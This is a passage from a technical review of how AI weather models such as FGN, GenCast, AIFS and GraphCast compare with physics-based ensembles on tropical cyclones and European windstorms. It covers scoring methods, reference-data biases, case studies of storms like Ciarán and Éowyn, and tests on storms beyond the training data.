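The NLL leaves out members that lose the storm. This is unlikely to explain FGN's advantage, because FGN kept the storm in more of its members than ECMWF's ensemble did. FGN also has a better CRPS for the fields around the cyclones, a score that covers all 53 storms whether or not the tracker found them.

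The earlier period gives weaker evidence for AI models in general. GenCast had a better NLL than ECMWF's ensemble on 68% of storms, and FourCastNet 3 did on 58%. But both AI models started from ERA5, which benefits from later observations, while ECMWF's ensemble started from live data. The models' ranking also depended on storm strength, because FourCastNet 3 did steadily worse as the storms' peak category rose, while ECMWF's ensemble did worst on Category 2 storms. The comparison also spans different versions of ECMWF's ensemble, which the centre upgraded several times, halving its grid spacing to 9 km in June 2023. The larger AI advantage in 2025 can't simply be attributed to training on operational analyses, because the storms and the models both changed.

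When the team compared percentile regions, FGN also placed the strongest winds and lowest pressures best in 2025, with GenCast second and ECMWF's ensemble last. The order was the same on overlap, two distance measures and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The gaps were largest in the first seven and a half days. The order was also the same for the storm's footprint, which is the strongest wind or lowest pressure at each place over the whole forecast.

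These results cover only storms known to have become hurricanes or typhoons, so they can't show whether the models give the right probability that a cyclone will form.

### A better CRPS with weaker peak winds

In the 2021–2023 setting, GenCast's and FourCastNet 3's CRPS differed by about 1% over the whole globe. In boxes around the cyclones, GenCast's CRPS was about 4–6% lower than FourCastNet 3's from one to nine days ahead. But up to about six days ahead, GenCast's peak winds were weaker than FourCastNet 3's and farther below ERA5's.

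The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. The CRPS near cyclones is averaged over every grid point in a large box and over seven quantities, including sea-level pressure and winds at two heights, while the peak wind comes from a single grid cell. In a hypothetical box of 5,000 cells, the storm's strongest winds fill 25. Model A's winds are 10 m/s too weak in those 25 cells and off by 0.9 m/s elsewhere. Model B's winds have no error in those 25 cells and are off by 1.0 m/s elsewhere. The average error is 0.95 m/s for model A and just under 1.00 m/s for model B, so A scores 5% better despite badly underestimating the strongest winds.

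FourCastNet 3's smaller bias may partly come from errors that cancel, and the reference was ERA5, whose own peak winds are too low.

The 2025 results also show that a lower CRPS doesn't guarantee a smaller bias in peak wind. FGN had a lower CRPS than GenCast both globally and around cyclones, and both AI models improved on ECMWF's ensemble by a larger percentage near cyclones than over the globe. But FGN and GenCast underestimated peak wind by similar amounts at short and intermediate lead times, while the bias of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10%. Even after further training on operational analyses, the distributions of the AI models' winds and pressures were closer to ERA5's than to those of the analyses. This suggests that the original training data had a lasting effect, though the study didn't isolate the cause. The AI models' underestimate shrank at long lead times, perhaps only because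 many of the storms had died out by then.

### Too little spread, and too much

For winds in 2025, the rank histograms of FGN and GenCast were U-shaped at intermediate lead times and for whole footprints. The analysed wind fell outside the ensemble too often, especially above it, so the AI ensembles had too little spread and their winds were somewhat too weak. The histogram of ECMWF's ensemble was dome-shaped, which indicates too much spread. All three histograms were nearly flat at long lead times, but few storms were left to test.

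A rank histogram, like an error, depends on the reference data. In 2021–2023, ERA5's winds fell below every member of ECMWF's ensemble too often. This is more likely because ERA5's winds are too weak than because the forecasts were too strong, which would be the usual explanation.

These histograms are for wind at each grid point, so they don't directly test track uncertainty. An ensemble could have too little spread in wind but about the right spread in position. A service that uses the ensemble members to estimate the chance of hurricane-force wind at a port needs both spreads to be right.

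### Whether wind and pressure go together

A model could forecast plausible ranges of wind and pressure but combine them wrongly, for example by giving deep storms light winds. Chalumeau and colleagues checked for this by taking the highest wind and lowest pressure around each storm from every ensemble member at every forecast time, ranking the winds and pressures separately, and calculating the correlation between the ranks. A correlation of −1 would mean that a lower pressure always came with a stronger wind.

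For the 2025 storms, the rank correlation was −0.83 in FGN and −0.84 in GenCast, compared with −0.88 in ECMWF's operational analyses. The AI models therefore reproduce most of this correlation, even though their storms are too weak. For 2021–2023, the correlation ranged from −0.83 to −0.84 in the three ensembles and was −0.86 in ERA5, with overlapping confidence intervals.

FGN's result is more surprising than GenCast's because GenCast's training targets the joint pattern, while FGN's training applied a CRPS penalty to each quantity at each grid point separately. Nothing in that penalty directly required wind and pressure to match, yet FGN learned nearly the same relationship between them. This suggests that its members are coherent weather maps rather than independent guesses at each point.

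Rank correlation isn't affected by errors that keep the values in the same order, so it wouldn't change if a model halved every wind speed. The test therefore doesn't show that the wind speed is right for a given pressure, which a forecaster would need in order to convert one into the other. The calculation also pools weak and mature storms, and the contrast between them probably accounts for much of the correlation.

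### Why TCBench first favoured a physics-based ensemble

The first results from TCBench, the public test set by Gomez and colleagues, were less favourable to AI ensembles. TCBench tests forecasts of an existing storm's track and intensity for up to five days, with IBTrACS as the reference and persistence and the average behaviour of past storms as baselines. In the first version, from January 2026, the physics-based GEFS had a better track CRPS on the storms of 2023 than GenCast or Google's FNV3, an earlier name for its cyclone-trained FGN model. GEFS was also slightly ahead of the unadjusted AI models on intensity.

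That doesn't directly contradict Chalumeau and colleagues, who did not test GEFS. The two studies also differ in most other ways:

| | TCBench, first version | Chalumeau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based ensembles | GEFS and ECMWF | ECMWF |
| AI ensembles | GenCast and FNV3 | GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN |
| Seasons | 2023 | 2021–2023 and 2025 |
| Forecasts | Many per storm, up to 5 days | One per storm, up to 15 days |
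| Position score | CRPS | NLL |
| Source of tracks | Google's own for its models, an international archive for GEFS and ECMWF | The same tracker for every model |
| Missing forecasts | Replaced by persistence | Left out, with detection rates given separately |

The treatment of missing forecasts probably matters most. TCBench's first version replaced each missing forecast, as Hu and colleagues did, with a storm that stayed where it started. Suppose ensemble A has a five-day CRPS of 200 km but is missing 20% of its forecasts, while ensemble B has a CRPS of 350 km and is missing only 5%. If a stationary storm is off by 1,500 km, A's score becomes 460 km and B's about 408 km, so B ranks ahead even though its actual forecasts are much worse.

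Gomez and colleagues saw this effect among the single forecasts. AIFS had the smallest track errors beyond 24 hours, which they attributed largely to its having fewer gaps to fill. A gap deserves a penalty if the model lost the storm, but not if nobody had published a forecast for that start time.

TCBench's November 2026 version no longer fills the gaps and uses a newer set of WeatherNext Cyclones forecasts. In the North Atlantic, WeatherNext Cyclones now has a track CRPS of 20.7 km at 12 hours and about 218 km at five days, compared with 32.6 km and 405 km for GEFS. This reverses the earlier ranking, but the two models were scored on different cases, with far fewer for WeatherNext Cyclones, so better forecasts may not explain all of the reversal.

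The new version also checks track calibration directly. It draws a circle around the ensemble's average position, sized to hold 70% of the members, and counts how often the real storm falls inside. For GEFS, the storm fell inside 55–68% of the time at the lead times shown. For WeatherNext Cyclones, the share was also below 70% at every lead time except 96 hours, when it was 71%. WeatherNext Cyclones was therefore somewhat overconfident at most lead times, even though its track CRPS at five days was about half that of GEFS.

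An ensemble can also give a probability of rapid intensification, from the share of members that predict it. Gomez and colleagues counted a forecast as a "yes" when at least 30% of members did. Across all basins, WeatherNext Cyclones correctly predicted 49% of cases, and 43% of its "yes" forecasts were false alarms. GenCast correctly predicted 6% of cases, and GEFS and ECMWF's ensemble less than 1%. In the North Atlantic, however, no model's probabilities had consistently better Brier scores than a forecast based on the average behaviour of past storms.

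## Checking extratropical storms

Warning agencies compile best tracks for tropical cyclones, but there is no equivalent international archive for extratropical storms. Researchers take these storms' positions, central pressures and peak winds from analyses and reanalyses instead. Central pressure is also a poorer guide to the worst winds than in tropical cyclones, as these winds often blow far from the centre.

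### References without best tracks

Even catalogues of past windstorms can come from a reanalysis. *From Winter Storm Thermodynamics to Wind Gust Extremes* (2025) uses one from the EU's Copernicus service that lists 118 severe European storms between 1979 and 2021. The catalogue's makers found the storms by running a tracker on ERA5 and keeping those with winds of at least 25 m/s (49 knots). Comparing an AI model with this catalogue would therefore be another check against ERA5, and it would miss any storm whose winds fall below the threshold only because ERA5 underestimates them.

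The main alternative is ECMWF's operational analysis, which has a 9 km grid. *Forecast biases of extratropical cyclones classified by their diabatic heating intensity* (Yu, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of ERA5, partly because the forecasts being tested started from it and because ERA5 was systematically drier than those forecasts. Its disadvantage is that the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, helps produce it. If the IFS makes some kinds of storm too weak, the analysis may too, and the IFS forecast will then look unbiased.

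### Pressure centres and vorticity centres

Some trackers place the centre of an extratropical storm at the lowest pressure, as in *Geospatial Diffusion-based Evolution Synthesis (GeoDES) for Augmentation of Location-Sparse Phenomena* (2026). Others place it at the highest vorticity, a measure of how fast the air spins around a point. *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026) uses vorticity calculated from the pressure pattern near the surface, while Dacre and colleagues use the vorticity of the wind at 850 hPa.

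The two centres can be far apart, because these storms usually form where the surrounding pressure already slopes steeply. Take an invented round low with a Gaussian profile, a depth D of 20 hPa and a radius L of 300 km. Let the surrounding pressure fall by 2 hPa every 100 km towards the pole. The lowest pressure then lies where the low's own slope cancels the background slope:

(D × r / L²) × exp(−r² / 2L²) = 0.02 hPa per km

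This gives r = 95 km, so the pressure minimum is 95 km poleward of the low's middle. The vorticity maximum stays in the middle, because an even slope in pressure adds a uniform wind, which has no vorticity. If one tracker used pressure for the forecast and another used vorticity for the reference, a perfect forecast would have a track error of 95 km.

If the same low were only 8 hPa deep, its own slope would never reach 2 hPa per 100 km. It would have no pressure minimum but would still have a vorticity maximum, so a vorticity tracker can detect a storm at an earlier stage.

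Vorticity also peaks in thin strips along fronts, and a finer grid shows more of these strips. Dacre and colleagues therefore smooth the vorticity to a scale of about 2.8 degrees (310 km) and remove the largest weather patterns before searching for storm centres. This makes comparisons between models with different grids fairer, but the positions somewhat less precise.

### Where the strong winds blow

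Gray and Volonté (2024), in *Extreme low-level wind jets in Storm Ciarán*, describe four airstreams that can bring damaging winds:

- The warm conveyor belt is a broad current of warm, moist air that rises ahead of the cold front.
- The cold conveyor belt flows at low level on the poleward side of the storm and hooks around the centre. In a mature storm it ends up blowing in the direction the storm is moving, which strengthens the wind at the ground.
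- The dry intrusion descends from high in the atmosphere behind the storm, towards the cold front.
- The sting jet descends over a few hours from the tip of the hooked cloud around the centre, and produces a patch of strong wind perhaps 50–100 km across.

A sting jet is only about two to four cells wide on the 0.25-degree grid that most AI weather models use. Sting jets, cold conveyor belts and dry intrusions can all bring strong winds to the same side of the storm, so surface observations alone rarely show which one caused them.

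A storm's strongest winds can be far from its lowest pressure. When Storm Éowyn crossed Ireland and Scotland on 24 January 2025, the lowest pressure in the UK was on the Hebridean island of Tiree, according to the Met Office's *Storm Éowyn, 24 January 2025* (2025). The strongest UK gust, 100 mph (45 m/s), was at Drumalbin in Lanarkshire, more than 200 km to the south-east.

### A winter of 1,008 cyclones

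The largest check of AI models on these storms is by Dacre and colleagues. They ran seven AI models once a day from 1 October 2023 to 31 March 2024 and compared the resulting 183 ten-day forecasts per model with those of the IFS. The models included FengWu and FuXi, two Chinese models that appear less often in tropical cyclone tests.

The tracker found 1,008 cyclones in ECMWF's operational analysis of the northern hemisphere that lasted at least 48 hours and spent some time north of 30°N. A forecast cyclone matched a real one if each of its first four positions, six hours apart, was within 4 degrees (about 445 km) of the analysed position at the same time. The forecast cyclone also had to exist at the start of the forecast or form within three days, so that spurious storms that formed later couldn't match real ones by chance.

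The analysis contained an average of 38.3 cyclones in each ten-day period.

| Model | Cyclones per forecast | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Pressure bias by day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFS | 47.4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | Near zero |
| AIFS | 47.2 | 0.71 | 0.43 | Under +5 hPa |
| GraphCast | 45.5 | 0.67 | 0.44 | Under +5 hPa |
| Pangu-Weather | 45.4 | 0.65 | 0.46 | Under +5 hPa |
| FourCastNet version 2 | 43.5 | 0.63 | 0.45 | Under +5 hPa |
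| FuXi | 39.9 | 0.67 | 0.36 | About +10 hPa |
| FengWu | 37.7 | 0.65 | 0.34 | About +10 hPa |
| Aurora | 35.7 | 0.67 | 0.29 | About +10 hPa |

A real cyclone that a model places more than 4 degrees from its actual position counts as both a miss and a false alarm, so the IFS's false-alarm rate of 0.44 can include storms that did exist. The three models with the fewest false alarms also have the largest pressure biases. Some of their apparent advantage probably comes from false storms that were too weak for the tracker to find.

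Most of the AI models had track errors indistinguishable from those of the IFS. AIFS and FuXi had smaller errors than the IFS from day 4 to day 8. By day 10, every model's average error was over 10 degrees (1,110 km). From day 4, storms in FengWu, Aurora and FuXi moved too slowly. A storm that moves 15 km/h too slowly for 24 hours ends up 360 km behind, which Dacre and colleagues equate to a delay of about 12 hours for a typical cyclone.

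For the first three or four days, the AI models' absolute errors in central pressure grew at about the same rate as the IFS's. But the AI models made storms too shallow at every lead time, while the IFS had almost no bias for the first eight days. The study's headline figure, a bias of more than 5 hPa by day 10, combines four models that stayed below 5 hPa with three that reached about 10 hPa. The bias was the same whether measured against ERA5 or the operational analysis, so the coarser grid of the training data is unlikely to be its main cause.

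**Peak wind.** Every AI model underestimated the peak wind from the first six-hour step, whereas the IFS had no bias. Against the operational analysis, the AI models' absolute errors were 2–3 m/s at six hours. By day 10 they reached 4–5 m/s in AIFS, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet, and about 10 m/s in FengWu and Aurora. FuXi's error doubled at day 5, when it switches to a second network tuned for longer lead times. Errors were larger when the wind exceeded 21 m/s, although selecting the strongest cases makes almost any imperfect forecast look too weak.

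Wind errors, unlike pressure errors, depended heavily on the reference. The AI models' wind errors were 1.5–3 m/s smaller when measured against ERA5. GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and AIFS then had absolute errors similar to those of the IFS measured against its own analysis, as did FuXi up to day 5. Their peak winds were still 1–1.5 m/s too low. Insurers often assume that damage rises with the cube of the wind speed, in which case this shortfall would lower the estimated damage from a 25 m/s wind by more than a tenth.

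The different starting states complicate the comparison. Dacre and colleagues started the AI models from ERA5 and the IFS from its own analysis. When they scored the forecasts against that analysis, the IFS had an advantage for the first day or so because it had started from the reference itself, while the AI models had started with ERA5's weaker winds. Scoring the AI models against ERA5 removes this disadvantage, but their winds are still about 1 m/s too weak within six hours. However, ERA5 gave the AI models some later observations and the kind of input they had trained on, so the test may overstate how well they would do with live data.

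The results are most certain for the first few days. The number of matched tracks rose to more than 3,000 on day 2 but fell below 500 by day 7. The same cyclone appears in forecasts from several successive days, and the study's confidence intervals don't account for that repetition, so they are probably too narrow. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Storm Ciarán

Storm Ciarán killed at least 16 people in Europe in early November 2023 and cut power to about 1.2 million French households. Its central pressure fell by 34 hPa in 24 hours, from 988 to 954 hPa. Charlton-Perez, Dacre and colleagues (2024), in *Do AI models produce better weather forecasts than physics-based models?*, tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and two versions of FourCastNet on it. They started the forecasts at 00:00 UTC on 31 October, two days before the peak winds:

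| Source | Central pressure, 06:00 on 2 November | Peak wind, 00:00 on 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | 954 hPa | 34 m/s |
| ERA5 | 954 hPa | 30 m/s |
| Six physics-based forecasts | 950–953 hPa | 30–40 m/s |
| Four AI forecasts | 951–955 hPa | 25–26 m/s |

The four AI models predicted central pressure at least as well as the physics-based models, but they all underestimated wind speed, by 8–9 m/s compared with the operational analysis and still by 4–5 m/s compared with ERA5. The real shortfall may have been larger, because some coastal stations measured stronger winds than the analysis showed.

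ERA5's weaker winds and the coarse grid don't explain the weak bias well. The team started the AI models from ECMWF's operational analysis, so ERA5's weaker winds were not in the input. A physics-based forecast made with the ERA5 system, on a similar grid, did not have the bias, so the coarse grid alone isn't enough to explain it.

Even in forecasts that began only 24 hours before the peak, winds at 850 hPa were still 4–6 m/s too weak in GraphCast and the first FourCastNet, and 6–8 m/s too weak in Pangu-Weather and the second FourCastNet. That level is more than a kilometre above the surface, so the error was not confined to the air near the ground.

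In *Evaluating the forecast skill of machine-learning weather prediction models*, Hewitt, Volonté and colleagues (2026) found a pattern similar to Ciarán's when they tested eight AI models on six damaging UK storms from the same winter. The models generally predicted winds from large conveyor belts well but underestimated those from sting jets and the smaller cold conveyor belt. No model was consistently the best. A version of Aurora with a 0.1-degree grid predicted extreme winds no better than the coarser models did, so a finer grid alone doesn't guarantee stronger jets in the forecast.

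### How a deep low can have weak winds

Wind depends on how steeply the pressure changes from place to place. For air circling a stationary low, above the layer that friction slows, the wind speed V satisfies

V²/r + f × V = (pressure gradient) / ρ

Here r is the distance from the centre, ρ is the air density, and f represents the effect of the Earth's rotation, about 0.00011 per second at 50°N. The central pressure doesn't appear in the equation. It depends on the total change in pressure from the storm's edge to its centre, and many different slopes can add up to the same total.

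Suppose two storms both have a central pressure of 954 hPa and a pressure of 1000 hPa at 500 km from the centre. In the first, the pressure rises evenly, by 9.2 hPa per 100 km. In the second, 16 hPa of the rise occurs between 200 and 300 km from the centre. With an air density of 1.25 kg/m³, the wind 250 km from the centre is about 31 m/s in the first storm and 44 m/s in the second. A model that smoothed the second storm into the first would have no error in central pressure, but its wind at 250 km would be 13 m/s too low.

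In real storms, fronts help create these steep slopes. Ciarán's strongest winds lay south-west of the centre, near the end of a bent-back front, a boundary between warm and cold air that wraps around the low. The AI models put this front in roughly the right place but made the temperature contrast too gradual. In ERA5, a narrow hook of high vorticity ran along the front, but in the AI forecasts it was wider and weaker. None of the AI models produced the narrow band of very strong surface wind.

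The pressure slope may not explain the whole error. Charlton-Perez and colleagues calculated the winds that should balance the smoothed pressure patterns, and the strongest of these were not clearly weaker in the AI models than in the physics-based ones. They still suspected that the shape of the pressure field contributed to the error, but their calculation was too imprecise to confirm this or rule it out.

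Yu and colleagues found evidence of a second cause, nearer the ground. They examined 12-hour forecasts from AIFS and the IFS for winter storms over the North Atlantic, North Pacific and Southern Ocean, when each storm was deepening fastest. AIFS had a smaller average pressure bias than the IFS but a larger wind bias. The part of its surface wind that follows directly from the pressure gradient was about right, but the rest, which depends partly on friction, was too weak. They averaged these components over the area within 750 km of the centre, so the result doesn't rule out an additional error in narrow jets.

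Their study also found that AIFS had a smaller pressure bias than the IFS partly because errors of opposite sign cancelled. Its typical error was only slightly smaller. The IFS was biased too, making storms too shallow at this stage, especially those that drew a lot of heat from condensing water vapour. Dacre and colleagues averaged over whole storm lifetimes, which could have hidden such a bias.

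An AI model with 0.25-degree cells can produce cyclone winds about as strong as ERA5's. *Training-free hydrostatic adjustment and limiters allow stable multi-year rollouts* (2026) describes simulations with a corrected version of FourCastNet 3. At 6–18 months, average winds around its North Atlantic and European cyclones were within 0.24 m/s of ERA5's at the time of lowest pressure. The total area of strong wind was 99% of ERA5's, compared with 41–58% for Aurora, AIFS and an older NVIDIA model. The study attributes part of the difference to FourCastNet 3's probabilistic training. The simulations tested whether the model produces realistic storms in general, so they don't show whether it can forecast a particular one.

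### Éowyn, Amy and the stations that failed

Éowyn gives the clearest example of a deep forecast low with weak winds. Magnusson, Duffy and Creagh, in *Forecasts for Storm Éowyn*, compared two 30-hour forecasts with ECMWF's analysis for 06:00 UTC on 24 January 2025:

| Source | Central pressure | Peak mean wind |
|---|---|---|
| Operational analysis | 941 hPa | 38 m/s |
| IFS | 940 hPa | 44 m/s |
| AIFS Single | 935 hPa | 30 m/s |

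AIFS predicted a storm that was 6 hPa too deep, with a peak wind 8 m/s too weak. Judged by pressure alone, AIFS would have seemed to overestimate the storm's strength. The IFS had almost the right pressure, but its wind was 6 m/s above the analysis. A few members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble predicted much stronger winds. One had a mean wind above 50 m/s at Mace Head on the Irish coast, where the station measured a national record of 39.4 m/s. ECMWF traced such extremes largely to the way it varied surface friction between members.

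The analysis can't show how strong the wind over the sea was, because no available buoy was near the probable maximum. The Marine Institute's *Data buoys provide critical ocean data during Storm Éowyn* reports sustained winds of 114 km/h (32 m/s) at its Mace Head buoy, which kept working throughout the storm. That reading is a useful check at one point, but a sting jet could pass close to the buoy without reaching it.

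*Severe storms in the age of machine learning* (Karmouche, Hewson and Magnusson, 2026) compares ECMWF's models with weather station observations for both Éowyn and Storm Amy. Amy crossed northern Scotland on 3 October 2025 and provisionally set a UK October low-pressure record of 947.9 hPa (Shetland News, *New UK record for October low pressure set in Baltasound*, 2025). The forecasts of Amy started at 00:00 UTC on 2 October. AIFS Single was slow to deepen the storm and was still a few hPa too shallow at midnight on 3–4 October, but later matched the storm's depth very well. The peak winds in AIFS Single were too weak. Those in the first member of the AIFS ensemble were stronger, at about 27 m/s, but still too weak.

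The wind interrupted data from some stations. According to the Met Office's *A week after Storm Amy and high-pressure is here*, Tiree measured a gust of 96 mph (43 m/s) before a power cut stopped its readings, and stronger gusts may have followed. During Éowyn, Mace Head's readings went missing from the data ECMWF was using, so the observed wind appeared to peak at 06:00 UTC. Ireland's weather service, Met Éireann, later recovered them.

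Failures like these are most likely where the wind is strongest. Suppose a station measures 30 m/s and loses power, and the wind then reaches 36 m/s. A forecast of 27 m/s appears to be only 3 m/s too low, although the true error is 9 m/s, and a perfect forecast of 36 m/s appears 6 m/s too high. If the station nearest the storm's centre fails, the lowest remaining pressure reading is too high, and a forecast storm that is too shallow can look accurate.

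Karmouche and colleagues compared the highest forecast wind in a large box with the highest reading from any station inside it. They left out stations above 500 metres, which probably excluded Storm Amy's strongest winds, and the forecast peaks were over the sea, where there are few instruments. A perfect forecast should therefore exceed the highest station reading. A forecast below that reading is fairly strong evidence of a bias towards winds that are too weak, while a forecast above it may be right. A study should list the stations that stopped reporting and, where possible, recalculate the scores after their owners recover the data.

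AIFS doesn't forecast gusts, which often cause the damage. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026), a study of power cuts, found that none of the AI models in a large US forecast archive provided gusts. It estimated them by adding half the difference between the winds at 100 metres and 10 metres to the wind at 10 metres. With 25 m/s at 10 metres and 33 m/s at 100 metres, the estimate is 29 m/s. Ciarán's strongest measured gust was 57.5 m/s. If the forecast winds are too weak, the gust estimate will usually be too weak as well.

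### Three storms in February 2020

Storms Ciara, Dennis and Jorge hit the UK within three weeks in February 2020. Afargan-Gerstman (2025), in *Do AI models predict storm impacts as accurately as physics-based models?*, tested GraphCast and Pangu-Weather on all three, with forecasts that started about a week before each storm's peak. The scores are mean absolute errors for pressure and wind averaged over a large box around the UK, with ERA5 as the reference:

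| Forecast | Pressure, all three storms | Wind, all three storms | Pressure, Ciara | Wind, Ciara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 3.2 hPa | 1.24 m/s | 2.1 hPa | 1.57 m/s |
| Pangu-Weather | 4.7 hPa | 1.12 m/s | 4.4 hPa | 1.00 m/s |
| IFS ensemble mean | 5.9 hPa | 1.23 m/s | 5.5 hPa | 0.99 m/s |
| Best IFS member | 4.5 hPa | 0.81 m/s | 4.2 hPa | 0.77 m/s |

For Ciara, GraphCast had the smallest pressure error and the largest wind error. Across all three storms, its pressure error was little more than half that of the IFS ensemble mean, but its wind error was no smaller than the ensemble mean's.

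Neither IFS row gives a fair comparison. The ensemble mean blurs storms that its members put in different places, and its pressure minimum over the UK was 20–25 hPa too shallow. Afargan-Gerstman chose the best of the 50 members after the event, by its wind error, and no forecaster could have known in advance which one it would be. The data were also on a 1.5-degree grid, far too coarse to resolve a sting jet, so the test covers general windiness over the UK but not the damaging peaks.

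*Building Machine Learning Limited Area Models* (2025) looks at Ciara's winds in more detail, using regional AI models and station readings. Three days into the forecast, the Swiss model still reproduced the stronger winds in Alpine valleys, as its physics-based counterpart did. The Danish model's forecasts were noticeably smoother than those of the physics-based model.

Afargan-Gerstman also checked whether errors in pressure and wind were correlated. The strength of the correlation was 0.71 for the IFS ensemble mean, 0.45 for Pangu-Weather and only 0.11 for GraphCast. The study suggests that the AI models may not capture physical constraints. However, averaging alone could explain the IFS correlation, because when the 50 members disagree, their mean has both a shallower low and weaker winds. For GraphCast, the size of the pressure error gave almost no indication of the size of the wind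 error, though this result comes from only three storms.

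## Testing on storms stronger than those in the training data

A model's average error over past storms is a poor guide to its error on a record-breaking storm, because record storms are so rare that they barely affect the average. If a model's central-pressure error averages 8 hPa over 99 ordinary storms and reaches 50 hPa on one record storm, the average over all 100 is 8.4 hPa.

The record storm may also be stronger than any in the model's training data. The equations in a physics-based model apply to storms of both 880 hPa and 980 hPa, although the grid may be too coarse to represent the deeper one. An AI model is trained only to fit past weather, and nothing guarantees sensible output for a storm deeper than those it was trained on. Researchers use the term "gray swans" for storms that are physically possible but absent from the historical record.

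### FourCastNet without the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created gray swans by withholding strong storms from training. They used FourCastNet and ERA5 data for 1979–2015. Each training sample is a map of the whole globe, so to remove a storm they had to remove every map that contained it. They made five training sets and trained the model five times on each, from different random starting values, which gave 25 models.

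| Training set | Maps removed | Forecasts of the strongest storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Deepened fairly well, though somewhat too weak |
| No strong cyclones | All with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics (25% of maps) | Barely passed 980 hPa |
| Random | The same number, but none with such a cyclone | About as good as the full set |
| No strong western Pacific cyclones | Those with a pressure below 988 hPa in that basin | Worse than the full set, but many storms well below 970 hPa |
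| No strong North Atlantic cyclones | The same for the North Atlantic | Likewise |

The test storms were the 20 from 2018–2023 whose central pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Storms are too weak in ERA5, so their real central pressures were lower. The team treats these storms as ERA5's equivalent of Category 5, and the 988 hPa limit as roughly the start of Category 3. The forecasts of each storm began from 51 slightly different starting states, so the five models trained on each training set made 255 forecasts per storm.

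When forecasts started a day before the storm's central pressure fell below 988 hPa, the models trained without strong cyclones partly captured the first day of deepening, but then their storms almost stopped deepening. In forecasts started a day after the storm had passed 988 hPa, it weakened and its pressure rose back towards the values in the training data. No forecast reached the lowest pressures in ERA5. A few fell to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable, and it later broke down.

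In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by about 74 knots in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the model trained on the full training set took Lee's central pressure below 970 hPa, about a day late. When strong cyclones were left out of training, every forecast weakened Lee at first and kept its pressure above 980 hPa for five days. Nothing in the output would have warned a forecaster that these forecasts were unreliable.

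The usual checks would not have revealed the problem either. With or without strong cyclones in their training data, the models were about equally accurate at predicting global weather, the tracks of the strongest storms, and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms.

### Help from another ocean

The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many midlatitude storms with central pressures below 988 hPa. These storms didn't help the model forecast strong tropical cyclones, because their winds are arranged differently around the centre and the model has to learn how the whole pattern develops.

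Training on strong tropical cyclones in one ocean helped the models forecast them in another. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data only in the western Pacific, the models still forecast all 13 test storms there to deepen, and forecast three of them about as well as models trained on the full data. The result for the North Atlantic was similar. This was surprising because the input data implicitly show which ocean a storm is in, so a model could have learned separate rules for each. The remaining shortfall may simply reflect the smaller number of strong storms in the training data.

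A storm that is unprecedented in the Atlantic is therefore an easier test than one that is unprecedented anywhere.

### What removal isolates

A smaller training set can't explain the failure, because randomly removing the same amount of data, with the same seasonal distribution, did not make the forecasts worse. The team also checked whether the wind and pressure around each storm were in physical balance. Within about 200 km of the centre they were not, even in the models with full training. Those models forecast the storms far better, so the imbalance is unlikely to explain the failure either. The likely cause is the lack of strong storms in the training data.

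However, the experiment covers only FourCastNet, an early model that makes single forecasts. Sun and colleagues expect other AI models to behave the same way because they also learn to turn one state of the atmosphere into the next. That is reasonable, but they didn't test it. Each of the 25 training runs took about a week on four graphics processors, or roughly 700 processor-days in total, and newer models take more computing to train.

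The gap between training and test storms was also artificially wide. Current models train on data that include Category 5 storms, and the next record may be only a few hPa deeper than the last. The models trained without strong cyclones forecast storms about 8 hPa deeper than their training limit before the deepening stopped. The experiment therefore shows that training data can limit how strong a storm a model forecasts, but not that current models will reach such a limit at the next record.

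### Records of heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested existing models on weather beyond their training range. For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. Anything more extreme in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. For example, if the strongest March wind in a cell had been 18 m/s, every higher value in March 2020 counted. On land outside Antarctica, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

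This test covers local heat, cold and wind records. It doesn't assess storm tracks or central pressures, and it excludes hurricanes over the sea. A wind speed that sets a local record may be ordinary elsewhere. If the training data contain no 15 m/s winds for a sheltered valley, they still contain them for thousands of other places. One windstorm can also break records in many neighbouring cells, so the 53,345 records represent far fewer separate events.

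The team compared HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, and with live-data versions of the first two. Over all cases in 2020, the AI models had smaller wind errors than HRES at nearly all lead times, and all but Pangu-Weather had smaller temperature errors at most lead times. On the record-breaking cases alone, HRES had the smallest errors for heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time, and its advantage was greatest in the first few days.

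The AI models forecast too few record-breaking events and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record, as if the forecasts were capped near that record. HRES had a much smaller bias. Zhang and colleagues concluded that AI models have a structural problem with extrapolation. They expected AI ensemble models to share it because those models train on the same data.

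### Why choosing extreme outcomes makes good forecasts look weak

An error that grows the further a storm exceeds the record can also come from choosing cases by their outcome. The same selection makes unbiased wind forecasts look too weak for the strongest storms. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) warns that this practice can discredit even the most skilful forecast. It also favours forecasts that exaggerate, because false alarms are not counted.

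Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, derive the effect for a perfect average forecast, one that equals the mean of everything that could happen. Over all outcomes its average error is zero. If researchers keep only the outcomes above a threshold, then

average error = forecast − mean of the outcomes above the threshold

This is negative whenever the threshold excludes some possible outcomes. Raising the threshold makes it more negative or leaves it unchanged.

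Suppose that, under a given set of conditions, a storm's peak wind follows a bell curve centred on 120 knots with a standard deviation of 15 knots. Forecasting 120 knots every time gives the smallest average error.

| Storms scored | Share of all outcomes | Their mean peak wind | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 120 knots | 0 |
| Above 120 knots | 50% | 132 knots | −12 knots |
| Above 135 knots | 16% | 143 knots | −23 knots |
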